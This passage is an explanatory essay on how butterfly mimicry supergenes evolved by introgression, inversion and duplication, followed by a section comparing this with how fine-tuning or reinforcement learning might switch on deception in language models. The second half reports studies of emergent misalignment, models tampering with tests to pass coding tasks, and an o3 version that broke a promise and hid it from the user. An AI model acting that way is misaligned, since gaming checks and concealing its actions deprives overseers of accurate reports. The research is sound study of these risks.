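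Nobody knows what the first *H. numata* with P1 looked like. The best evidence among living morphs is probably *bicoloratus*, a dark morph of the Andean foothills whose chromosomes have P1 but no further inversions. It resembles common local species and, in earlier work that Jay and colleagues cite, had seven times the protection of morphs with the ancestral arrangement. But its allele may have changed in the two million years since the transfer, and most of the patterns associated with P1 in *H. numata* do not occur in *H. pardalinus*. The introgression may have supplied a complete pattern, a rough one or only some useful parts of one.

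Introgression therefore places the pattern's origin in another species but does not explain how it arose there. The long separation leaves time for many small steps, but also for one large mutation followed by a long period with little change.

### How later inversions extended the supergene

The known chromosomes with the neighbouring inversions P2 and P3 also have P1, so P1 presumably came first. Related species lack P2 and P3, so these two evidently arose within *H. numata*. The three inversions together cover about 1.8 million base pairs, more than four times the length of P1.

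P2 and P3 could have spread because they kept useful variants just outside P1 linked to it. Researchers later mapped loci for wing features inside the supergene, which makes this plausible.

The additional inversions also allowed a third class of alleles to exist. A chromosome with only P1 and one with all three inversions can still exchange DNA inside P1, where they have the same orientation, but not readily across P2 and P3.

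These arrangements make *H. numata* a less clear example of Haldane's sieve. Alleles with inversions are dominant over ancestral ones, as the sieve predicts, but *bicoloratus* is also dominant over morphs whose additional inversions arose later. This exception does not refute the sieve, because an inversion and its associated pattern may differ in age.

### Predators and rare warning patterns

Several morphs have persisted in *H. numata*, although predation should favour whichever warning pattern is most common. *Warning signals are under positive frequency-dependent selection in nature* (Chouteau, Arias and Joron, 2016) measured this advantage by placing soft artificial butterflies at Amazonian sites with different mixtures of warning patterns. Protection increased steadily with a pattern's share of the local community and levelled off above a threshold. Only the most common patterns reached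 this threshold, and most of the other established patterns were incompletely protected.

A pattern's protection depends on how common it is among all the local species that share it. A new morph can be very rare within *H. numata* and still be well protected if birds already know the pattern from *Melinaea*. P1 could therefore have been useful from the start if the first butterflies to carry it resembled a common local species.

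Selection for a single morph also weakens because protection levels off once a pattern is common enough. If, hypothetically, a pattern gained full protection at 20% of the community, patterns at 25% and 40% would be equally safe, and predation would favour neither. A morph whose models are scarce would still be at a disadvantage.

Predators can attack a butterfly with an unfamiliar warning pattern more often than a camouflaged one. In their Peruvian field experiment, Arias and colleagues also put out models of *H. numata* morphs from other areas and of *Pierella hyceta*, an edible, camouflaged butterfly. The odds that a predator attacked a *Pierella* model were about 0.6 times the odds for an unfamiliar *H. numata* pattern. This supports the idea that a conspicuous mutant faces a fitness valley when it doesn't resemble anything local predators avoid.

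### Why the inversions do not replace the ancestral chromosome

The ancestral arrangement persists even where the inverted morphs have far better protection, although selection by predators alone should eventually eliminate it there. In 2021, Paul Jay, Mathieu Chouteau and their colleagues reported a reason, after comparing the survival of caterpillars with different combinations of arrangements. Caterpillars with the same inverted arrangement on both chromosomes survived very poorly, according to *A key role for deleterious mutations*, an account from CEFE, the French research centre where Jay worked. Those with one inverted and one ancestral chromosome survived about as well as those with no inversion. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes the inversions' harmful effect as recessive and lethal.

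CEFE attributes the deaths to harmful mutations and to insertions of transposable elements, stretches of DNA that can copy themselves into new places. Both can build up in an inversion while it is rare, because most copies of the inversion are then paired with an ancestral chromosome that hides their recessive faults. The same may have happened with *engrailed* in *P. dardanus*. Recombination could produce an inverted chromosome without a particular fault, but usually only in the few butterflies that have two inverted copies.

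The inversion itself is unlikely to cause the harm in *H. numata*, because all *H. pardalinus* appear to have two copies of P1 and evidently survive. Most of the harm must therefore come from mutations that are absent from *H. pardalinus* or harmless in it.

A simple model shows how poor survival with two copies keeps both arrangements in the population. Let *q* be the frequency of the inverted chromosome. Give butterflies with one inverted copy a fitness of 1. Butterflies with none have a fitness of 1 − *s* because predators attack them more often, and those with two have a fitness of 1 − *t* because many die as caterpillars. With random mating, an inverted chromosome has an inverted partner with probability *q*, so its average fitness is 1 − *tq*. The average for an ancestral chromosome is 1 − *s*(1 − *q*). These are equal when

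*q* = *s* / (*s* + *t*).

If two copies are always fatal, *t* is 1. With *s* at 0.25, the inversion settles at a frequency of 0.2, so 36% of eggs have at least one inverted chromosome and 4% have two. The inversion spreads when it is rarer than this and declines when it is more common. Even a much larger mimicry advantage could not raise its frequency above one half, because so many copies would be in caterpillars that die.

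The model relies on dominance, since a butterfly with one inverted copy has the highest fitness only if it is a good mimic. It also has only two arrangements, whereas *H. numata* has at least three. CEFE reports that all heterozygotes survive well, presumably including butterflies with P1 alone on one chromosome and all three inversions on the other. These butterflies have two copies of P1, so the two types of inverted chromosome must carry different harmful mutations. A new type would then have an advantage while rare, which helps explain how several morphs can coexist.

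Harmful mutations are a less convincing explanation for the survival of the ancestral arrangement in the first generations after the introgression, because a strongly favoured chromosome can spread through a population much faster than it is likely to accumulate new mutations. Either the chromosome that entered *H. numata* already carried recessive harmful mutations, or something else, possibly differences in the local abundance of *Melinaea* species, kept the ancestral arrangement from disappearing at first.

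*Mutation accumulation opposes polymorphism* simulated harmful mutations in supergenes over 200,000 generations. In some runs, butterflies with two copies of one arrangement became inviable while those with two copies of the other survived, much as in *H. numata*. This happened almost only in the larger populations, when mutations were fully recessive and there was no gene conversion. It was more common when the two arrangements had diverged for longer.

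Mate choice also helps to maintain the polymorphism. In experiments in *Polymorphism at a mimicry supergene maintained by opposing frequency-dependent selection pressures*, *H. numata* preferred mates of a different morph. This preference gives rare morphs more willing partners, which counteracts the advantage that predators give to common ones. CORDIS suggests that the preference may have evolved because of the harmful mutations. If both parents have one copy of the same inverted chromosome, a quarter of their offspring inherit two copies, whereas none do if one of the parents is a *silvana* butterfly.

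### A supergene that grew by duplication

*Danaus chrysippus*, the African monarch, is a toxic butterfly whose warning pattern varies mainly from region to region. A supergene on chromosome 15 contains the *B* locus, which determines whether the forewing background is brown or orange, and the *C* locus, which determines whether the forewing has a black tip with a white band.

In *Stepwise evolution of a butterfly supergene via duplication and inversion*, Kim, De-Kayne and colleagues (2022) assembled the three known alleles of the *Danaus chrysippus* supergene and compared them with the corresponding chromosome of the monarch, *D. plexippus*, which they assumed to have the ancestral order. In all three alleles, a region of about 1.3 million base pairs had duplicated and broken up, and some of the fragments had flipped or moved. Three related species also have extra copies of genes from this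 region, so the duplications must predate their split from *D. chrysippus*.

The team used neutral DNA differences to estimate a minimum age for the duplications. *D. chrysippus* differs from the most distant of these three relatives at 8.5% of the relevant sites, and from the related genus *Tirumala* at 14.5%. *Danaus* and *Tirumala* separated about 12.7 million years ago, so the duplications are at least roughly 7.5 million years old (12.7 × 8.5/14.5).

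Four inversions in neighbouring regions followed. Duplicated sequences can cause inversions when two copies on the same chromosome face in opposite directions. The chromosome folds into a loop, the copies pair, and an exchange between them reverses the segment in between. Fragments of the duplicated region border all four inversions on at least one side, which fits this mechanism.

Family trees of the inverted regions show that different arrangements coexisted before *D. gilippus*, an American species, split off about 4.1 million years ago. One inversion arose after that split. The region of suppressed recombination therefore grew in stages over millions of years.

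Kim and colleagues also propose that duplication can suppress recombination without an inversion. If old copies diverge and different chromosomes then lose different copies, the remaining copies may be too dissimilar to pair. They suggest this might explain the *doublesex* polymorphism in *Papilio memnon*, which has no known inversion.

Growth of the supergene in stages does not prove that the wing pattern evolved in stages, because an inversion may have no effect on the wing, and a single change in a gene can alter the pattern without an inversion. In *D. chrysippus*, the argument for several steps is based on the pattern having at least two separate loci.

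### New combinations from old alleles

In *Incomplete recombination suppression fuels extensive haplotype diversity*, De-Kayne, Gordon and colleagues (2025) examined these loci in 174 genomes from 14 regions of Africa and southern Europe. Background colour was most strongly associated with variants near *yellow*, a gene involved in making dark pigment, and the forewing tip with variants in the duplicated region. Several other chromosomes had smaller effects on background colour, so the supergene does not control the whole phenotype.

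The team had expected three groups of supergene sequences, one for each known allele, but found at least six. They also found many natural recombinants, with exchanges between neighbouring inversions and within them.

At least twice, recombination moved a variant near the gene *yellow* for dark colour onto a chromosome with a different history. Each exchange could create a new combination of forewing features in one generation, much as recombination within *doublesex* did in *P. polytes*. An inversion that blocked all recombination would prevent such combinations, so occasional recombination may help a supergene produce new morphs. It also allows selection to remove harmful mutations.

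### The same genes in many mimics

*H. numata* belongs to a mimicry ring, a group of species that share a warning pattern. The ring includes more than 100 species of butterflies and moths from five families. If these patterns could evolve in many ways, they should often involve different genes in different species. *Genetic parallelism underpins convergent mimicry coloration in Lepidoptera* (Ben Chehida, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2026) tested this in seven butterfly species and one day-flying moth. The youngest lineages in the study separated about a million years ago, and the butterflies and the moth separated about 120 million years ago.

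Researchers compared 285 wild-caught butterflies with and without a yellow forewing band, from four species in three genera. In every species, the strongest association with the band was inside *ivory*, the RNA gene that overlaps *cortex* and affects dark colours. In three of the four, the variants that matched the band perfectly lay within an interval of about 1,200 to 2,100 base pairs. These intervals are in similar positions in the gene, but their sequences do not clearly resemble each other.

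The amount of black on the hindwing mapped near another gene, *optix*, in four species. Gene knockouts in one of them, *Mechanitis messenoides*, confirmed that both genes affect wing color. Disabling *ivory* turned black and orange scales yellow, and disabling *optix* turned orange scales black. In developing forewings of the banded form, *ivory* was inactive exactly where the yellow band would appear.

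Close relatives could have the same switch because one acquired it from another, as *H. numata* acquired P1. To test this, Ben Chehida and colleagues examined another 222 genomes from 24 species in three genera. The species had exchanged DNA elsewhere in their genomes, but variants for mimetic patterns seemed to have crossed between them only near *optix* in the genus *Melinaea*. Undetected insertions or deletions could still have passed between species, but the best explanation is that separate mutations changed the same parts of the same genes.

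*H. pardalinus* shows that P1 does not correspond to a single wing pattern. In 82 offspring of hybrids between two of its subspecies, variation in the yellow of the forewing mapped to a region of chromosome 15 that contains *ivory*. Since P1 is present throughout the species, variants other than the inversion itself must account for this variation.

### A moth with a similar inversion

Of the other species in the study, the moth *Chetone histrio* is the most like *H. numata*. Two forms live together in Peru, one striped and one orange and black, and they differ in several features of both pairs of wings. A moth's form corresponds perfectly to its genotype at an inversion of about a million base pairs that contains *ivory*. Striped moths have two copies of the ancestral order, while orange-and-black moths have one or two inverted copies, so the inversion is dominant, like P1.

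One end of the moth's inversion lies between the same two genes as one end of P1, and the other ends are within eight genes of each other. The inversions must have arisen separately, because the moth and butterfly lineages are far older than P1. Four other *Heliconius* species, including *H. sara*, share another inversion of this colour-pattern region, which *Synteny-Based Genome Assembly for 16 Species of Heliconius Butterflies* describes as independently derived.

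In most of the other species that Ben Chehida and colleagues studied, the forms live mainly in separate areas. Their wing features depend on loci on different chromosomes, and they have no inversion like the moth's. An inversion is more useful where two forms live and breed together, because recombination would otherwise keep mixing their features. The contrast between these butterflies and the two locally polymorphic species fits this explanation, but two examples are few. As in *H. numata*, the inversion also makes it hard to tell which of the moth's variants affect the wing.

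### What gene reuse implies about the size of the steps

Ben Chehida and colleagues conclude that evolution has few routes between these warning patterns and that the steps "tend to be few and large in size". The reuse of *ivory* and *optix* is good evidence that the routes are few. Mutations in most developmental genes would probably damage other parts of the body, but a change in a CRE of a colour gene can alter one part of the wing. Some parts of these genes may also mutate more often than others.

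For this mimicry ring, Punnett was at least partly right that different butterflies share a limited stock of hereditary factors. But the factors are not the same in all mimics, since the loci that switch swallowtails between forms are at *doublesex* and probably *engrailed*. Even within the ring, the black at the forewing tip of *Melinaea menophilus* mapped to a region between two other developmental genes.

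The evidence for large steps is less direct. In *M. messenoides*, only five variants, all within about 1,500 base pairs, are perfectly associated with the yellow band. One of them could switch the whole band on or off, a large change in a conspicuous marking. But the band could require several of the five, and earlier mutations in the same place could have produced a smaller or fainter band before the present one evolved.

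The researchers also take their results as evidence that modifiers lie next to the switch genes rather than being scattered across the genome, but their study was better suited to finding switches than modifiers. They compared markings that are mostly either present or absent, using 40 to 111 butterflies each time, so they could easily have missed variants that slightly adjust a band's shape. They also could not have detected a modifier shared by both forms of a species.

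In *M. messenoides*, the forewing band depends on *ivory*, while variants in three adjacent regions near *optix* are associated with black in different parts of the wings. A lineage could evolve from one warning pattern to another through a few changes to single markings, each conspicuous but smaller than a change to the whole wing. Arias and colleagues found that intermediates that closely resemble a local warning pattern can share its protection, so some sequences of changes may avoid the deepest fitness valleys.

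## Experiments on small changes to neural networks

A single change near *doublesex* or *ivory* can alter a large part of a butterfly's wing because it acts on an existing developmental system. The same kind of change might be possible in an artificial neural network, a computer program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. If one small change to the weights could switch on coordinated deception, a network that had always behaved well could become deceptive with little warning.

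Like the markings on a mimetic wing, the parts of a coordinated deception have to fit together. The network would have to make a false statement although it gives the true answer in other circumstances, keep its later statements consistent with the false one, and hide the evidence.

A researcher who searches for the one change that triggers a behaviour can show that a small change can activate machinery the network already has. The researcher learns almost nothing about whether training would produce deception through such a change, because training doesn't search in that way.

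### What counts as a small change

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the activations by grids of weights, called matrices. A matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns has 25 million weights, and a large model has hundreds of matrices.

The smallest possible change is to one weight. It alters one number in the matrix's output, in proportion to one number in its input.

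A rank-one update adds to the matrix *W* the product of a column vector **b** and a row vector **a**<sup>T</sup>:

*W*′ = *W* + **ba**<sup>T</sup>.

Each vector has 5,000 entries, so about 10,000 numbers specify the update. That is 0.04% of the matrix's 25 million weights, but far more than the one number needed to change a single weight. The update can change every weight in the matrix. For an input **x**, it changes the output by (**a** · **x**)**b**, so **a** determines which inputs the update affects and **b** determines what the effect is. A change to one weight is the special case in which each vector has a single non-zero entry.

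A direction in activations is a list of 5,000 numbers, one for each activation at some point in the network. In steering, researchers add a multiple of this list to the activations while the model is running, without changing the weights. They can control the behaviour by adjusting only the multiple, called the strength, because they have already chosen the other 5,000 numbers.

### Changing one weight or one number

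Some large language models can depend heavily on a single weight. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of Llama-7B's roughly 7 billion weights to zero. This cut the model's average accuracy on seven tests from 70% to 35% and made it produce gibberish. Removing 7,000 other unusually large weights cut the average by less than one percentage point. The critical weight creates a very large activation that persists through the later layers.

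This experiment resembles a gene knockout and has the same limitation. It can show that a model needs a weight, but not that the weight switches the model between two kinds of behaviour. Yu and colleagues also multiplied the critical weights of several models by factors of up to three, which improved accuracy slightly at best. They did not measure deception.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models but saw no effect in five others. They had chosen the weights in the unaffected models by size alone, so those models may have critical weights that the search missed.

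The researchers then trained only the most important weights and froze the rest. In a model with about a billion weights, training between 100 and 8,192 of them reduced accuracy on four-choice questions from 61% to about 25%, the level expected from guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers instead raised accuracy to 64%, and low-rank updates to whole matrices raised it to about 67%. Training only the weights a model most depends on is evidently a poor way to teach it something new. The researchers again did not measure deception.

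Training a single number can improve a model if that number controls many weights at once. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) multiplied each trained number by a fixed random matrix, combined the result with the main patterns in the model's existing weights, and added it to matrices throughout the network. They used reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to give answers that a grader scores highly. On school mathematics problems, training one number raised accuracy by about four percentage points, and training 13 raised it from 76% to 91%.

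Elsewhere the same paper reports that the untrained model scored 88% on this test, so part of the larger gain may come from learning the answer format the grader requires. With 13 trained numbers, the model scored only 83% when it learned from worked solutions instead of rewards. Morris and colleagues suggest that a reward carries little information but nearly all of it is relevant, so a tiny update can hold it.

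Their result is good evidence that very little new information can redirect abilities a model already has. But those abilities were mathematical, and the one number acted through a pattern of changes the researchers had fixed beforehand.

### Bad behaviour from narrow training

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers, such as praise for dictators, to questions that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. When they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

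Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate of bad answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. These rates count harmful answers of any kind, including ones that involve no deception, such as openly recommending a crime.

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues then looked for the smallest update that would have this effect, again measuring broad misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that a rank-one update to a single matrix was enough. It also reports that models with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent, though that figure may not come from the rank-one version.

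A rank-one update is the closest thing in these experiments to a single genetic switch. But the researchers chose its form and froze every other weight, so training could change the network only through that update. The experiment shows that a change this small can be sufficient, but it doesn't show whether unrestricted training would produce one.

Turner and colleagues also reported a sharp transition during training, when the direction of the update rotated and misalignment appeared. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce it by training a 14-billion-weight model alternately on risky and sound financial advice. They saw a sudden rotation around step 200 of the first phase, but it didn't recur in later phases and didn't coincide with a change in the model's answers. Their comparison is imperfect because they compared the rotation in a rank-one update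 with misalignment rates from a larger update. Still, a transition that appears in one phase of one run is weak evidence of a general switch.

Even a real jump in behaviour could come from gradual changes in the weights, and a behaviour with more parts can appear more abruptly as each part improves smoothly. Suppose that a deception succeeds only if the model makes 20 suitable choices in a row. If training gradually raises the probability of each choice, *p*, from 0.8 to 0.9 and then to 0.99, the probability of completing the deception, *p*<sup>20</sup>, rises from 1% to 12% and then to 82%.

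### Machinery that exists before fine-tuning

Training a model on flawed code could affect its answers about dictators if both depend on something the model has already learned. Wang and colleagues looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, each with its own direction. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice and picked out the features that had become more active.

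The most influential feature, which the researchers named "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering the original GPT-4o along this feature's direction produced malicious answers, and steering fine-tuned models the opposite way suppressed them. Wang and colleagues propose that the model learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens its imitation of characters who would give such advice, including their other behavior.

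In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in four other models. Fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and steering a single feature produced misaligned answers of any kind up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for the source of these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

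Nadaf tested more directly whether the mechanism exists before harmful fine-tuning, using a model that had not been fine-tuned in this way. The model processed the same text twice, with an instruction that described the speaker as reckless in one pass and careful in the other. The differences in activations between the two passes gave a small set of directions, which overlapped strongly across four unrelated subjects.

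Adding these directions to the untouched model caused more misalignment as the strength increased, up to 45%. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 28% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. However, the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so its effect may not be specific to the spread of that behaviour to other subjects. All the measurements come from one model.

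Nadaf also tried blocking the corresponding directions in the weight changes instead of in the activations. This had no effect, and misalignment still reached 27%. Training seems to have reached the same activations by changing the weights in other ways. Similarly, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) points out that separately trained models that share a direction may still use different components to produce it. A simple change in activations can therefore have a complicated and variable cause in the weights.

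### Experiments that measured deception

Broad misalignment turns out to be a poor guide to deception. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and scored deception separately from seven other kinds of bad behaviour. They expressed each increase as a share of the room left for one:

Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*),

where *r* is the rate before fine-tuning and *r*′ the rate after it.

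Deception rose in all eight models, although the increase in one was close to zero. For nine of the 13 datasets, deception changed the most. Scores on the eight questions that most researchers use accounted for only 28% of the variation in deception. Fine-tuning on one set of incorrect mathematics gave a score of zero on those questions but an average deception shift of 0.31.

These numbers make the effect look larger than it was, because the test prompts already drew deceptive answers 46% to 70% of the time before fine-tuning. Gemma-4-31B's shift of 0.425, for example, would raise a starting rate of 60% to 77%. The scoring also compares answers with a reference, so some of the increase could come from lost knowledge. The updates had rank 32 and covered many matrices, so the study doesn't show what a rank-one update would do.

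Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, used a stricter definition of dishonesty. They first asked a model a factual question neutrally, then put it in a situation with a reason to lie, such as selling a product with a known fault. They counted an answer as dishonest if it contradicted the model's neutral answer, which largely separates lying from ignorance.

An 8-billion-weight Llama model scored 34 on one part of an honesty test after fine-tuning on incorrect mathematics, compared with 57 after fine-tuning on correct mathematics. Flawed code lowered the score on another part from 71 to 37, but incorrect mathematics raised it. On a separate test of deception, the overall rate after fine-tuning on severely flawed code was almost identical to the rate before any fine-tuning.

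The best evidence that one direction can affect deception comes from an appendix to Wang and colleagues' paper. They studied models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by tampering with the tests. These models scored zero for broad misalignment, but they more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools they did not have. The researchers found a feature that responds to conversations in which one character lies to another. Steering ordinary GPT-4o along its direction made the model more likely to give these false answers and to remove safety checks.

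So a change along one direction can increase two related kinds of bad behaviour in a model that was not trained to cheat. But both tests were short, and neither required the model to maintain a false story or hide its actions over a long task. None of these experiments produced deception by changing a single weight.

### How deception changed during one training run

Researchers have to compare stages of the same training run to learn whether training produces deception abruptly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a long period of reinforcement learning, which aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

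The researchers wanted to know how far the model's behaviour depended on what it had learned about its grader. A model that tries to please the grader behaves like one that tries to help the user whenever the grader and user want the same thing. The researchers therefore made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred one style of code and another authority, such as the company's leadership, preferred the alternative. The other set reversed these preferences. Comparing the two copies' behaviour shows whose preference the model follows.

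The later versions sided more with the grader, on average, across 14 coding tests. The difference changed comparatively little when the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities. The rise in siding with the grader was nearly steady on two of the four main tests and less certain on the other two.

The team then applied the method to honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finished tasks while leadership wanted honesty, and the other said the reverse.

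| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finished tasks | Broke it when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap widened from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify figures in a report, gave a similar result. In one example from the promise test, the late version made the promise, broke it and did not tell the user. This is closer to coordinated deception than a false answer to a single question is.

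The early version already broke promises, however, so deception did not first appear between these two stages. It did become more dependent on the documents' claims about the grader. The honesty comparison has only two stages, so it can't distinguish a steady rise from a jump. The four stages of the coding tests fit gradual change better, but a jump could still have happened between two saved versions. Because the study measured behaviour, it doesn't show how many weights were responsible.

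Wang and colleagues observed something similar in a smaller model related to o3. With a lenient grader that overlooked tampering, the model came to cheat on about 80% of programming tasks, and it gave false answers about missing tools more often as training went on. With a strict grader, it almost never cheated, and its false answers became less frequent.

They also found that internal changes can precede visible ones. When only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active, but the model gave no misaligned answers. Those appeared only once the share of bad examples reached somewhere between 25% and 75%. These were separate models trained on different mixtures, not stages of one run, but they show how a gradual internal change can look abrupt when only the model's answers are visible.

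### Where the comparison with butterflies holds

The comparison between neural networks and mimetic butterflies is an inference from two separate bodies of evidence, since none of these studies compares the two. It applies to only some features of mimicry.

Fine-tuning seems to act through characters that a model has already learned, much as the new CREs of *doublesex* in *P. alphenor* seem to act through older links to other wing genes. The evidence for networks is better in one way, because researchers can examine a copy of the model saved before fine-tuning, whereas the butterflies that lived before mimicry evolved are gone.

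A model trained on stories about liars has learned combinations of behaviour that people had already put together, and learning them took an enormous amount of training. A new deceptive pattern could therefore appear suddenly after fine-tuning but have a long history in human writing, like the wing pattern that may have entered *H. numata* with an inversion from another species.

Epistasis also has a counterpart, since the effect of a change depends on the starting network, much as the effect of an allele depends on a butterfly's genetic background. Domingues and colleagues used the same 13 datasets on every model, and the average shift across all eight behaviours ranged from 0.565 in one to 0.001 in another. Part of this difference may be technical, because the update reached fewer components of the least affected model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues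 (2026) found that a model's activations before fine-tuning help predict which questions it will answer badly afterwards.

Ordinary training has no counterpart to recombination. A useful change to one weight stays with the others at the next step, because no partner network contributes half of the weights. The linkage sieve is therefore no reason to expect the weights behind deception to lie close together. People can merge two trained networks by combining their weights, but this is a separate procedure.

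Dominance also has no counterpart in neural networks. A network has one copy of each weight, so it has nothing like an *Hh* female, and Haldane's sieve can't favour some changes over others. When developers train a single network, there are no competing morphs, so nothing in its training acts like negative frequency-dependent selection.

Genetic mutations and changes to neural networks differ most in how they arise. A mutation alters one place in the genome at random, and selection then acts on the result. Gradient training calculates which way to move each trainable weight to improve the score, then moves them all at once. In the common method that Nadaf analysed, the first step moves every trainable weight by about the same amount, some up and some down.

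For small changes, the effect on some measure of behaviour *f* is approximately the sum of the separate contributions:

Δ*f* ≈ Σ (∂*f*/∂*w*<sub>i</sub>) Δ*w*<sub>i</sub>.

If changes to 25 million weights each contribute one ten-millionth of a unit, they add up to 2.5 units, but undoing any one of them would make no visible difference. Training can therefore change behaviour a lot without a switch like those breeders found in butterflies. Even if a single weight could turn on deception, there would be no particular reason to expect training to use it.

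Neural network training could have a loose counterpart to a fitness valley. If a grader penalises clumsy deception but misses skilful deception, clumsy deception would score worse than either honesty or skilful deception. In a butterfly, one large mutation might cross such a gap. Gradient training mostly moves in small steps that improve the score, so a strict grader might keep a model honest. But a lenient grader that rewards crude first attempts leaves no valley to cross. The cheating model related to o3 that Wang and colleagues studied had learned under a grader of this kind.
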